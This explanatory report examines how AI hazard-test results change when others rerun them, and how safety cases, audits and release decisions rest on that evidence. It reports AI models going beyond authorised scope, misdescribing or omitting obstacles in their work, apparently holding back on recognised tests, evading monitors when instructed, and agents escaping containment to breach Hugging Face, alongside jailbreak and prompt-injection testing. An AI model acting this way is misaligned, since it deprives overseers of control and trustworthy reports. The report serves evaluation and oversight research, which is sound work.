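Outsiders have rarely rerun a hazard test and published the results. Most published repetitions either replicate a finding with new tests or cover general abilities such as mathematics and programming. They still show how much a result can change when someone else runs the test, and often why.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) reports its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran the tests on its own models, and both relaxed some filters outside the models. The tests covered conduct and safeguards, but neither company measured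 how much the other's models would help a novice make a weapon.

In one of its tests, StrongREJECT, OpenAI measured resistance to jailbreaks with 60 forbidden requests, each in about 20 variations, and an AI grader scored the answers. The two Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read many of the errors and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader, which often marked an answer as harmful when the model redirected the user instead of refusing bluntly. In one case, a landlord who despised babies, old people and disabled people asked what to tell prospective tenants. Opus 4 replied with lawful criteria such as credit score and rental history, and the grader counted this as a successful jailbreak. The correction is credible because the error had favored OpenAI's own models. Even after the correction, there was a larger gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and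 the other four models, which were clearly harder to jailbreak.

Anthropic's difficulties came from its harness, which it had built for Claude. In most of its tests with tools, the harness wrote tool calls as plain text instead of using OpenAI's own mechanism, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool errors in about 6 percent of transcripts. Another test measured covert sabotage, in which a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one without a monitoring model noticing. The Claude models succeeded much more often, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to problems with their testing tools, such as the harness discarding the models' private reasoning between turns.

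Anthropic's results also changed with its method. In one test, an AI agent worked from 250 prepared scenarios, and o3 did as well as or better than the Claude models on most measures. In another, an agent invented its own scenarios in 50 runs per model, and o3 showed no advantage over the Claude 4 models.

Both companies warned against precise comparisons, but their broader findings are more dependable. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would give detailed help with bombs and terrorist attacks, often after a simple request, when the models' instructions encouraged them to cooperate. OpenAI did not dispute this and said the findings broadly matched its own efforts to reduce such answers.

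### Joint exercises by government institutes

In late 2024, the US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes tested the same open model, Llama-3.1 405B, on the same questions. These included school mathematics problems from GSM8K and reading comprehension questions from SQuAD2.0, some of which have no answer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the scores.

| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 | Instructions for SQuAD2.0 |
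|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3% | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7% | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

Singapore and the US got different scores on GSM8K even though they had used the same worked examples. By sharing code and transcripts, the institutes traced the gap to token limits and the way the software extracted answers from the model's text. On SQuAD2.0 they had deliberately chosen different instructions, and their scores differed by more than 9 points. Chance can't explain this, because the margins of error were less than half a point.

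For the second exercise, the institutes agreed in advance on prompts for the hacking tests. In a separate test of answers in ten languages, human reviewers found mistakes in the automated grades, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi. Singapore ran this test in every language, and Australia and Japan repeated it in Mandarin and Japanese to see whether the computing environment affected the results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes these reruns but doesn't report how much the scores changed.

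The third exercise came closest to a hazard test. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two sets of capture-the-flag exercises on two open models, called E and F. They started from a common baseline and varied one setting at a time. Changing the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect, partly because the models found workarounds, such as running Python from the command line without the Python tool. Doubling the token budget from 2.5 to 5 million added almost no successes, although AISI has found large gains from bigger budgets with stronger models.

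The choice of exercises affected the results most. In one comparison, Model E solved 67.5 percent of the easier set and 10.5 percent of the harder one. Raising the temperature also lowered Model E's performance. The report's closing advice attributes this drop to Model F, which contradicts the report's results and is probably a mistake.

Faults in the test environment may have hidden some of the models' skill. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13 percent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 percent of Model F's. The instructions for one task were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues note that a more capable model could probably have worked around most of these faults.

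In another part of the exercise, the institutes tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private data. In French, AI judges disagreed with human annotators on 10 to 34 percent of results, depending on the judge and the type of task. Model B scored 8 points better on the leakage tasks in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that analysed the Farsi results suspects the model was worse at following malicious instructions in that language, and expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

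The number of institutes named in a report overstates how many ran the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes leading each of the three exercises also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and translated test data for the third exercise, but there is no record that it ran a model. Endorsement by nine institutes is therefore weaker evidence than nine separate runs would be. The US institute did not take part in the third exercise.

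Singapore and South Korea later tried a stricter design. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three agents the same 12 office and customer-service tasks in two environments that the institutes had built independently. None of the agents completed every task both correctly and safely. An agent falls short of that standard if it mishandles a single task, so the finding could hold even if the two environments differed greatly. The institutes had also agreed on the main scoring criteria, so building a second environment would not reveal a mistake in them.

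### One model, tested by its developer and by others

The US and UK institutes announced joint tests of two models in 2024, described in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The institutes did not repeat each other's work. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes their tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as "separate but complementary". Apparently only the US biology results were available, so outsiders could not compare them with the UK's.

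OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards against hacking as strong, but AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking "within hours" in pre-release tests, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. OpenAI says it dealt with the jailbreaks before the public release on 9 July 2026.

Three weeks later the nonprofit FAR.AI published a test of the safeguards on four leading models. FAR.AI combined publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks on each model, covering weapons, explosives and hacking. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol.

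OpenAI's repairs may explain the difference, or AISI's testers may have used better attacks than FAR.AI, which describes its own as basic. To find out, someone would have to try AISI's attacks, and new variations on them, against the released model. Without published results from such a test, the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's claim that the repairs worked.

The public results for GPT-6 Astra differ more sharply. The model never went outside its authorised scope in OpenAI's test but did so in 29.2 percent of AISI's runs. The two teams used different tasks, so both results can be correct, but AISI's shows that Astra does not always stay within scope.

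### Public trackers and who pays for them

FAR.AI now keeps its results on a public leaderboard. It found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, but found 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 448 for Grok 4.5. Finding the first one cost an average of about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $58 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI tested all four models under the same conditions, so these differences are easier to interpret than differences between scores in the four companies' own reports. FAR.AI is not a complete outsider, since it ran the sandbagging contest with AISI and Anthropic.

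Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. Its 17 benchmarks include tests of reward hacking and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best against prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attempts, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3 percent. Its tests also showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, a finding closer to SB 1047's critical harms than the reward-hacking scores are.

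Gray Swan says it funds the public tests itself and controls the findings. Its money comes partly from investors, who put in $40 million in a round led by Wing Venture Capital and Madrona. Gray Swan (2026) also names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its services. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for reward hacking. The models may deserve those places, but a company that ranks its customers' models should let others check the ranking. Nvidia's poor result is mildly reassuring, because Nvidia is helping Gray Swan develop 12 new benchmarks.

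Outsiders can't make such a check from a table of scores alone. The lowest reward-hacking rate, 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, comes from 25 scenarios. One pass-or-fail attempt per scenario would give a rate of either zero or at least 4 percent, so the figure must combine repeated attempts or partial scores. Outsiders need the transcripts and individual grades to find out which, and to see whether the grader made mistakes like those in StrongREJECT.

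### Corrections to tests of general ability

Tests of programming and mathematics have more public corrections than hazard tests do. Many more people use and inspect them, so their mistakes are more likely to be found. Their error rates don't carry over to tests of biological or hacking ability.

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent time horizon at 289 minutes. In January 2026 it measured the model again on a new set of tasks, and *Time Horizon 1.1* reports 320 minutes, 11 percent more. In March METR corrected the assumptions in its statistical model, which cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. The full cut would have lowered the Opus 4.5 estimate to 256 minutes, below the original figure, so the correction could have changed the estimate more than the new tasks did.

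SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix faults in real software. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4 percent) had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise scores rather than lower them.

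Epoch AI, a research organisation, corrected its FrontierMath benchmark in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 percent of the problems. The best score on the hardest tier rose from about 5 percent on the original 50 problems in July 2025 to 97.6 percent on the corrected 43 in September 2026. Most of that rise presumably came from better models, but the two scores don't show how much came from the corrections.

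A hazard test with the same faults as SWE-bench Verified would make a model look safer than it is. If 16 percent of the tasks rejected every correct solution, a perfect model would score 84 percent, and a developer with an early-warning threshold at 85 percent would never get a warning. Nobody knows how common such faults are in private hazard tests, because outsiders can't inspect them. OpenAI's audit suggests first checking the tasks that models fail, since the developer relies on those failures to claim safety.

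### Why the results moved

The table includes the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, on which GPT-6 Astra scored far higher once the harness preserved its reasoning.

| Case | Held fixed | Changed | Movement | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Singapore's score | Model and questions | Answer extraction, token limits | 89.9% to 96.2% | Scoring and harness |
| SQuAD2.0, three institutes | Model and questions | Instructions and examples | 73.3% to 82.7% | Harness |
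| ARC-AGI-3, maximum reasoning | Model and reasoning effort | Memory between moves | 62.7% to 98.6% | Harness |
| StrongREJECT | Models and requests | People checked the AI grader | Most of the gap between Claude and o3 or o4-mini disappeared | Scoring |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards | Model name | Repairs, attackers and attacks | Jailbreaks within hours, then none in 1,500 attacks | Model version or attack quality |
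| GPT-6 Astra going out of scope | Model name | Tasks and harness | 0% to 29.2% | Probably the tasks |
| Opus 4.5's time horizon | Model | Task set | 289 to 320 minutes | Tasks or chance |
| METR's March correction | Models | Statistical assumptions | Down by up to 20% | Analysis |
| SWE-bench Verified | Problems | Closer inspection | At least 82 of 500 problems flawed | Task errors |
| FrontierMath | Type of problem | Corrected problems | 42% had errors; effect on scores unclear | Task errors |

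The harness and the scoring seem to affect the results most. They account for the largest shifts traced to a cause, and METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to over 270 hours depending only on how METR scored cheating. The third joint exercise is the best evidence against this ranking, because changing the instructions and tools made little difference there. But those changes were small and the models were fairly weak.

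Task errors probably come next. They affected a large share of the problems in both audits, but one cannot tell from either audit's error rate how much a particular model's score would change. They are also the hardest to notice by comparing scores, because two teams using the same faulty task will get the same wrong result.

The effect of the model version is mostly unknown. miclchen warns that the checkpoint an outside tester receives may differ meaningfully from the released model, so two teams can disagree even if neither made a mistake. Chance matters little in tests with thousands of questions, but it can outweigh every other factor when testers run an expensive simulated attack only ten times.

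This order is a rough judgement from a few cases. Investigators also find some causes more easily than others, since a faulty answer extractor shows up in a transcript while a subtle change in training doesn't. Two teams that disagree should still compare transcripts and code before running the test again. If the three institutes had instead run GSM8K another hundred times, they would have measured the 6.5-point gap more precisely but still not known its cause.

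### Repeatable results can be wrong

In the third joint exercise, both models failed one hacking task in all ten attempts. The task required a file from the internet, and the test machine couldn't reach the site, although the file opened normally in a web browser. The failure was repeatable, but more runs on the same machine would have strengthened a false conclusion about the models' skill.

Agreement between institutes has the same limit. By the end of the pilot, the three institutes' GSM8K scores were within 2 points of one another, which is good evidence that they were measuring the same thing. It does not show whether Llama could help someone attack a power grid. Hazard tests can have this problem too if every team uses the same poor proxy for the dangerous task. In 2024 AISI wrote that outside tests could check companies' claims, but that the science was too young for such tests to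 certify a system as safe.

A result that nobody has repeated may still be right. AISI needed only one working universal jailbreak to show that the version of GPT-5.6 Sol it tested was vulnerable, and OpenAI fixed the problem without waiting for a second institute to find it. When a test finds no problem, the result is harder to accept from one team alone, because the model may be safe, but the team may also have missed an attack or used a broken tool. If nobody else can run the test, readers should at least see evidence that it would have caught a dangerous model, for example that it detected a weakness the testers had planted.

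## Deciding whether the evidence gives reasonable assurance

After testing, a developer might have a low score on a biology quiz, three successes on a simulated network, a jailbreak that took outsiders nine hours to find, and a clean record in a conduct test. It still has to decide whether to release the model. Someone has to explain how these results support the claim that the risk is not unreasonable, which assumptions the explanation depends on, and what would show it to be wrong.

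### How a safety case works

Engineers in other dangerous industries write down such an explanation as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the method formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers start a safety case early in development and keep it up to date until they decommission the system.

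*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a template for a safety case about cyberattacks. It starts with a broad claim, such as "the model cannot help cyberattackers". Nobody can test this directly, so the developer uses two methods to reach claims that can be tested. Decomposition splits the claim into parts, for example one for each kind of attack. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to check, so "the model is bad at finding flaws in real systems" becomes "the model scores below a chosen level on a set of exercises".

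Each step depends on an assumption, either that the parts cover the whole or that the exercises resemble the real work. The template lists these assumptions as "side-claims", along with "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

Goemans and colleagues do not express acceptable risk as a number. They think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical limit reliably, and that linking test scores to one would suggest more rigour than exists. They also leave it to someone else to decide how much risk is acceptable. A safety case therefore can't supply the definition of "unreasonable risk" that SB 1047 lacked, but it does show where the argument needs that definition.

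### An inability case for an invented model

Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a model called Plover through its own servers. The developer argues that Plover cannot carry out a damaging cyberattack or help with one, even with all safeguards off.

Following the template, the developer starts with the easiest attack that could do serious damage. In this attack, someone with technical knowledge but no hacking experience looks for flaws in critical infrastructure and tries to exploit them. If Plover can't raise that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, it probably can't enable harder attacks. All the figures in the table are invented.

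| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tested the easiest route to serious damage | Government specialists reviewed the threat model | Other attacks need at least as much ability | An easier route that governments keep secret |
| Low scores on the exercises mean little help in a real attack | With internet search alone, non-experts solve 10% of the exercises and apprentices 40% | The exercises resemble work on real equipment | The developer chose exercises that Plover fails, or Plover can combine skills that the exercises test separately |
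| Plover does not bring non-experts to apprentice level | Non-experts with Plover solve 15%; Plover alone solves 18% | The scoring is correct | Broken tools or wrong answer keys hid successes |
| Testers saw the best that Plover can do | Training on correct examples, large budgets, outside review of transcripts | Attackers have no much better methods or data | A state trains Plover on its own secret collection of software flaws, or Plover hides its ability even after training |
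| The developer would catch new kinds of attack after release | Monitoring, a procedure for revising the case, and a way to take Plover offline | Warnings come before serious damage | The damage is too fast, or the developer is reluctant to withdraw a profitable product |

The template treats each claim as true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest adding probabilities. If the developer is 95 percent confident in each of the five claims, and the claims are independent, it should be about 77 percent confident that all five are true (0.95^5). It would need to be about 99 percent confident in each claim to be 95 percent confident in the whole argument. If a claim turns out to be false, the developer no longer has its reason for calling Plover safe, although Plover may still be safe.

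The argument also has a gap, not shown in the table, in how it covers attacks that become larger or more frequent. A model might be of little use to a beginner but let an experienced criminal attack a hundred companies instead of one. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the template needs further work to cover such attacks. A full safety case would also have to cover biology, loss of control and other hazards, because several risks that are each acceptable can be unacceptable together.

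### When the model completes an attack range

Suppose a later checkpoint of Plover completes a full attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, although its scores on the exercises have hardly changed. Plover can evidently combine skills that the exercises test one at a time, so its low scores no longer show that it would be of little help in a real attack, and adding more such exercises would not change that.

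If the range had no human defenders, the developer could fall back on the narrower claim that Plover may still be unable to attack a well-defended power company. That would be reasonable if the original threat model specified defended targets and the developer now tests Plover against such targets. Otherwise, the developer is changing the standard after failing to meet it. The new claim might not hold for long, since OpenAI's models solved AISI's harder range within eight months of the first complete run on the easier one.

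If the developer can't support an inability claim, it needs evidence about safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates the inability argument as a set of red lines that a model must not cross. A case based on safeguards starts from the assumption that Plover has crossed the line, so it needs different claims:

- Skilled outsiders who attack the whole system, with enough time and knowledge of its design, rarely get useful help from it.
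- Monitors catch the attackers who do get through before they can cause serious damage.
- The people with unrestricted access are trustworthy, and the developer checks how they use it.
- Thieves can't get the weights, because they could run the model without any safeguards.
- Plover doesn't attack systems without permission, and monitors would stop it if it tried.

The developer has to test the safeguards together as well as separately. Suppose Plover's refusals miss 10 percent of harmful requests and a filter also misses 10 percent. If their failures are independent, together they let through 1 percent, but if the same disguise gets past both, they could let through nearly 10 percent.

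The claim about monitors depends on whether they can stop an attack in time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to complete AISI's "Zero Energy" range, compared with 42.6 hours for the older GPT-6 Astra. A monitor that stopped a similar attack after one hour would prevent most of it, but monitors that were once fast enough may become too slow as models get faster.

A sound argument that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe would hold no matter who ran it. A case based on safeguards can't justify publishing the model's weights, because it holds only while the developer keeps those safeguards working.

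### Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The model's system card also stated that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The two statements are compatible because CB-2 requires more than uplift. A model crosses it only if it can substitute for the scarce experts needed for a novel weapon.

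Testers can measure how much better a team works with the model. Deciding whether that help amounts to replacing an expert takes judgement, and CB-2 does not specify a threshold.

Anthropic had reworded the threshold the month before. Under the old wording, it would probably have been harder to find significant uplift and still place the model below the threshold. Anthropic called the change a clarification, which may be fair, because if any significant help crossed the line, every strong model would soon get the same label. But when a company rewords a threshold and a model falls below it a few weeks later, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company clarified its standard or lowered it.

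Anthropic made this judgement about its own model. SecureBio's later review concerns the August risk report.

Under SB 1047, Anthropic would have needed strong evidence about its safeguards whether or not Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2, because a model that gives well-resourced attackers significant help might "materially enable" mass casualties.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI judged first that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and then that its safeguards were good enough for release.

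The evidence that Astra could find and exploit software flaws was strong. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it built an attack on a hardened browser that took effect when the browser opened a web page file, and another that gave an ordinary user of an operating system administrator rights.

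OpenAI had to judge whether these measurements were enough to meet the Critical definition, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". If it was wrong, the error was a cautious one, because the finding brought stricter requirements.

The second judgement was that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Astra still let through 8.5 percent, about a fifth as many as Sol, and an attacker needs only one reliable jailbreak. The judgement therefore depends on how many of the requests Astra failed to refuse would be stopped by the filters and account monitoring.

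The evidence on Astra's own conduct was mixed. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, OpenAI found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with Sol. But when testers told Astra to commit some kinds of sabotage and avoid detection, it sometimes evaded the internal monitors. OpenAI was therefore relying partly on monitors that it knew Astra could sometimes evade, although only when instructed to. AISI's finding that Astra sometimes carried out forbidden attacks in simulation did not become public until 25 days after the release.

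OpenAI reduced the risk by limiting access. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers got the most advanced functions at first, and defenders were to get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI had to show that the safeguards would hold for ordinary customers and that the testers were trustworthy. The safeguards could also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

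OpenAI made the decision itself. Under its Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. The framework sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", so another company could have accepted all of OpenAI's measurements and still refused to release the model.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

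GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October, did worse than its predecessor in tests of conduct. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour. In some tests it inaccurately described what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

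Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and reporting to the user. The tests measured the model's conduct, but deciding what conduct was good enough required judgement. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain also said that the model had become less likely to ease off when a task got difficult, which is an improvement for users. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk that the model would do something nobody had authorised.

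OpenAI again decided on its own, and Jain explained the decision publicly. This is the clearest of the three cases in which hazard tests changed what a company did. The decision is also more credible than a favourable verdict would have been, because OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell.

The next release shows why the bar should be public. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted by thezvi, states that both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This resembles one of the faults that kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have had good evidence that the fault was milder this time, but customers can't check this without knowing how severe a fault OpenAI was prepared to accept.

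### OpenAI's rules for safety cases and staged review

On 28 September, the day the shelving became public, OpenAI called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI ability brings complications that aviation and nuclear power do not have.

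The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main recommendations. Several deal with ways in which a model could spoil the evidence about itself:

- Developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set levels of recognition that block further progress.
- Automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its reasoning.
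- Developers should keep transcripts in storage that nobody can edit afterwards.
- A serious alert should reach someone on call and automatically pause the affected run.

The recommendations only covered training. In November OpenAI described rules for three stages: research in isolated environments, use by its own employees, and release to customers. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

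The evidence OpenAI relies on changes with the stage of development. During research it can't yet trust the model's conduct, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and trains frontier models without live internet access. It also has its strongest models try to break out. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that employees then give a model wider access, including to the internet, internal messages and code. OpenAI then depends more on the model's alignment and on controls over what the model can do.

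The November post is vague about who has to agree. It says only that the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee "may" be involved in reviewing and overseeing the decisions.

OpenAI has also tested whether its new monitoring system would have caught the attack on Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the records through the system, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying that attack, so the replay is weak evidence that it would catch an unfamiliar one. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June OpenAI's staff received a warning but let the evaluation continue.

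A real incident on 20 September was a better test. A model in training used a network flaw to reach an outside chatbot. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But Mint reports that the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert.

In August OpenAI had set a much shorter deadline. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that staff should pause activity that likely breaches a critical security boundary unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule applied to this run, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

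IT之家 reports that OpenAI has since built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The September delay shows that OpenAI also has to make sure someone gives the order in time. A safety case that relies on monitoring should therefore count the whole time from the first forbidden act until the model stops.

### Levels of audit assurance

An outside reviewer's agreement with a safety case gives more assurance if the reviewer had the time and access to find its faults. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit supports.

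At AAL-1, or limited assurance, auditors usually spend a few weeks to a few months on one AI system. They can query several versions, read the chain of thought and switch the filters on and off. They also get limited private information about the system and the decisions behind it. AAL-2, or moderate assurance, takes months and also covers the company's practices. Auditors get deeper access to the system and receive extensive internal documents, including unredacted safety cases. They also interview staff in several departments and monitor some activity continuously. Auditors at the upper levels can be even more confident in their conclusions.

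By this standard, many pre-release assessments, which lasted about a week or less, have not reached even AAL-1. Apollo's four-month assignment at OpenAI is long enough for AAL-2, but the limits on its contact with staff make it harder to conduct the interviews that level calls for. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closer to AAL-2.

The levels rate the audit rather than the model. An AAL-2 audit could conclude with moderate confidence that a model is unsafe, so a company that advertises only its level leaves out what the audit found. The levels also differ from the reasonable assurance that accountants give, which requires the auditor to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion far enough. The descriptions of AAL-1 and AAL-2 specify time and access, but auditors with plenty of both can still use a bad test.

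Auditors also need falsifiable claims. OpenAI has given Apollo four, which thezvi quotes: training did not reward models for subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it in internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These could form part of a safety case. OpenAI's tests have raised doubts about the last claim, since Astra sometimes evaded monitors when told to.

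### Whether tests can establish safety

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but never that it has no more. They add that tests can't reliably predict what future models will do or robustly assess the risks from models that act on their own. They accept that testers who try hard enough can assess some risks of misuse, but conclude that developers should not rely mainly on tests to ensure safety.

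The opposing view is that reasonable assurance does not require proof. Under SB 1047's June text, reasonable assurance did not mean certainty, and people accept aircraft and power stations without certainty that they are safe. Different kinds of evidence can also make up for one another's weaknesses. In December 2026, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, OpenAI argued that fixed tests, observation of real use and searches by adversarial AI agents are more convincing together than any one of them alone. Goemans and colleagues argue more modestly that, although their template does not guarantee safety, writing down an imperfect argument makes a developer's reasoning more rigorous and shows others where they disagree.

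The Mythos 5 decision fits Barnett and Thiergart's argument well. Saying that a model has not crossed CB-2 puts an upper limit on its ability, and a better experiment or a more skilled team could show that the limit was too low. Biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra have the same problem. thezvi reports that the model did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's biology tests for the High threshold and slightly better on those for the Critical threshold. An outside assessor, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model held back on OpenAI's tests because it recognised them. Different tasks might also explain the gap, but until it is explained, OpenAI's own results are weak evidence of a limit.

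Recent events also support them on prediction and on models that act alone. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its "Zero Energy" range, but two did. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope, but in AISI's tests, Astra carried out forbidden attacks more often than Sol.

For GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, the argument about upper limits matters less. OpenAI had already accepted that the model was dangerous, so it needed to show that safeguards would prevent serious harm, not how dangerous the model was. A test of safeguards can't put an upper limit on the skill of future attackers either, and AISI broke GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking safeguards within hours. But a developer can repair a safeguard and close an attacker's account, so a failure need not end in catastrophe.

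Safeguards and monitoring can make up for uncertain tests more easily in hacking than in biology. A long attack on a computer network gives monitors many chances to step in while the attacker is still using the model. But someone who gets a usable biological weapon protocol from one conversation can leave with it, and the developer can't take it back. If the developer publishes the model's weights, safeguards and monitoring can't reliably make up for uncertain tests in either field.

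OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is consistent with both positions. The tests found a fault, which Barnett and Thiergart agree tests can do, and OpenAI acted on it, as developers must in any workable system of assurance. If the tests had found no fault, the decision about release would have been much harder to defend on their evidence alone.

The critics are right about any verdict that depends on a model being unable to do something, but a developer can still release a dangerous model responsibly if it can interrupt the harm, as the defenders argue. The defenders' argument requires a stated standard. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" doesn't provide one, because it is loose enough for the company to call almost any combination of tests and safeguards reasonable.

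### Judging a verdict and deciding when to reopen it

A reader who wants to judge a release decision can ask:

- Which version of the model does the verdict cover, and for which users and products?
- Does the developer argue that the model cannot do harm, will not do it, or can't get past the safeguards? Does the evidence match the argument?
- Did the developer fix the threshold and the pass mark before it saw the results?
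- What result would have led it to hold the model back?
- Would the tests have caught a dangerous model, including one that recognised them?
- Could one method defeat several safeguards at once, and has anyone tried?
- How long would it take to stop an attack, counting the time people need to decide?
- Who made the decision, who could have overruled it, and which outsiders saw the full evidence?

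A good verdict can still go out of date. Goemans and colleagues want developers to attach two procedures to a safety case, one for revising the argument when circumstances change and one for taking the model offline in an emergency. The developer should reopen the case when:

- it changes the model or its safeguards, or gives more people access to restricted functions, as OpenAI planned to do through Daybreak Blue;
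- it builds a new kind of product on the same model. OpenAI added a section on "dots", agents that are always on, to Astra's system card 26 days after release. An agent that never stops has more opportunities to exceed its authority than one that answers a single request;
- an outside test contradicts the developer's result, as AISI's test of Astra did;
- someone finds a general jailbreak, or a better harness raises the model's scores beyond the safety margin;
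- an incident or near miss occurs, even with another model, if the same safeguards failed;
- the developer finds a fault in a test or replaces it. OpenAI updated some of Astra's alignment tests in September and added the new results to the card;
- the date it set for retesting arrives.

A new safety case can take weeks to write, and customers keep using the model in the meantime. Before release, the developer should decide which functions it will switch off while it investigates, and who can order this without waiting for the full review.
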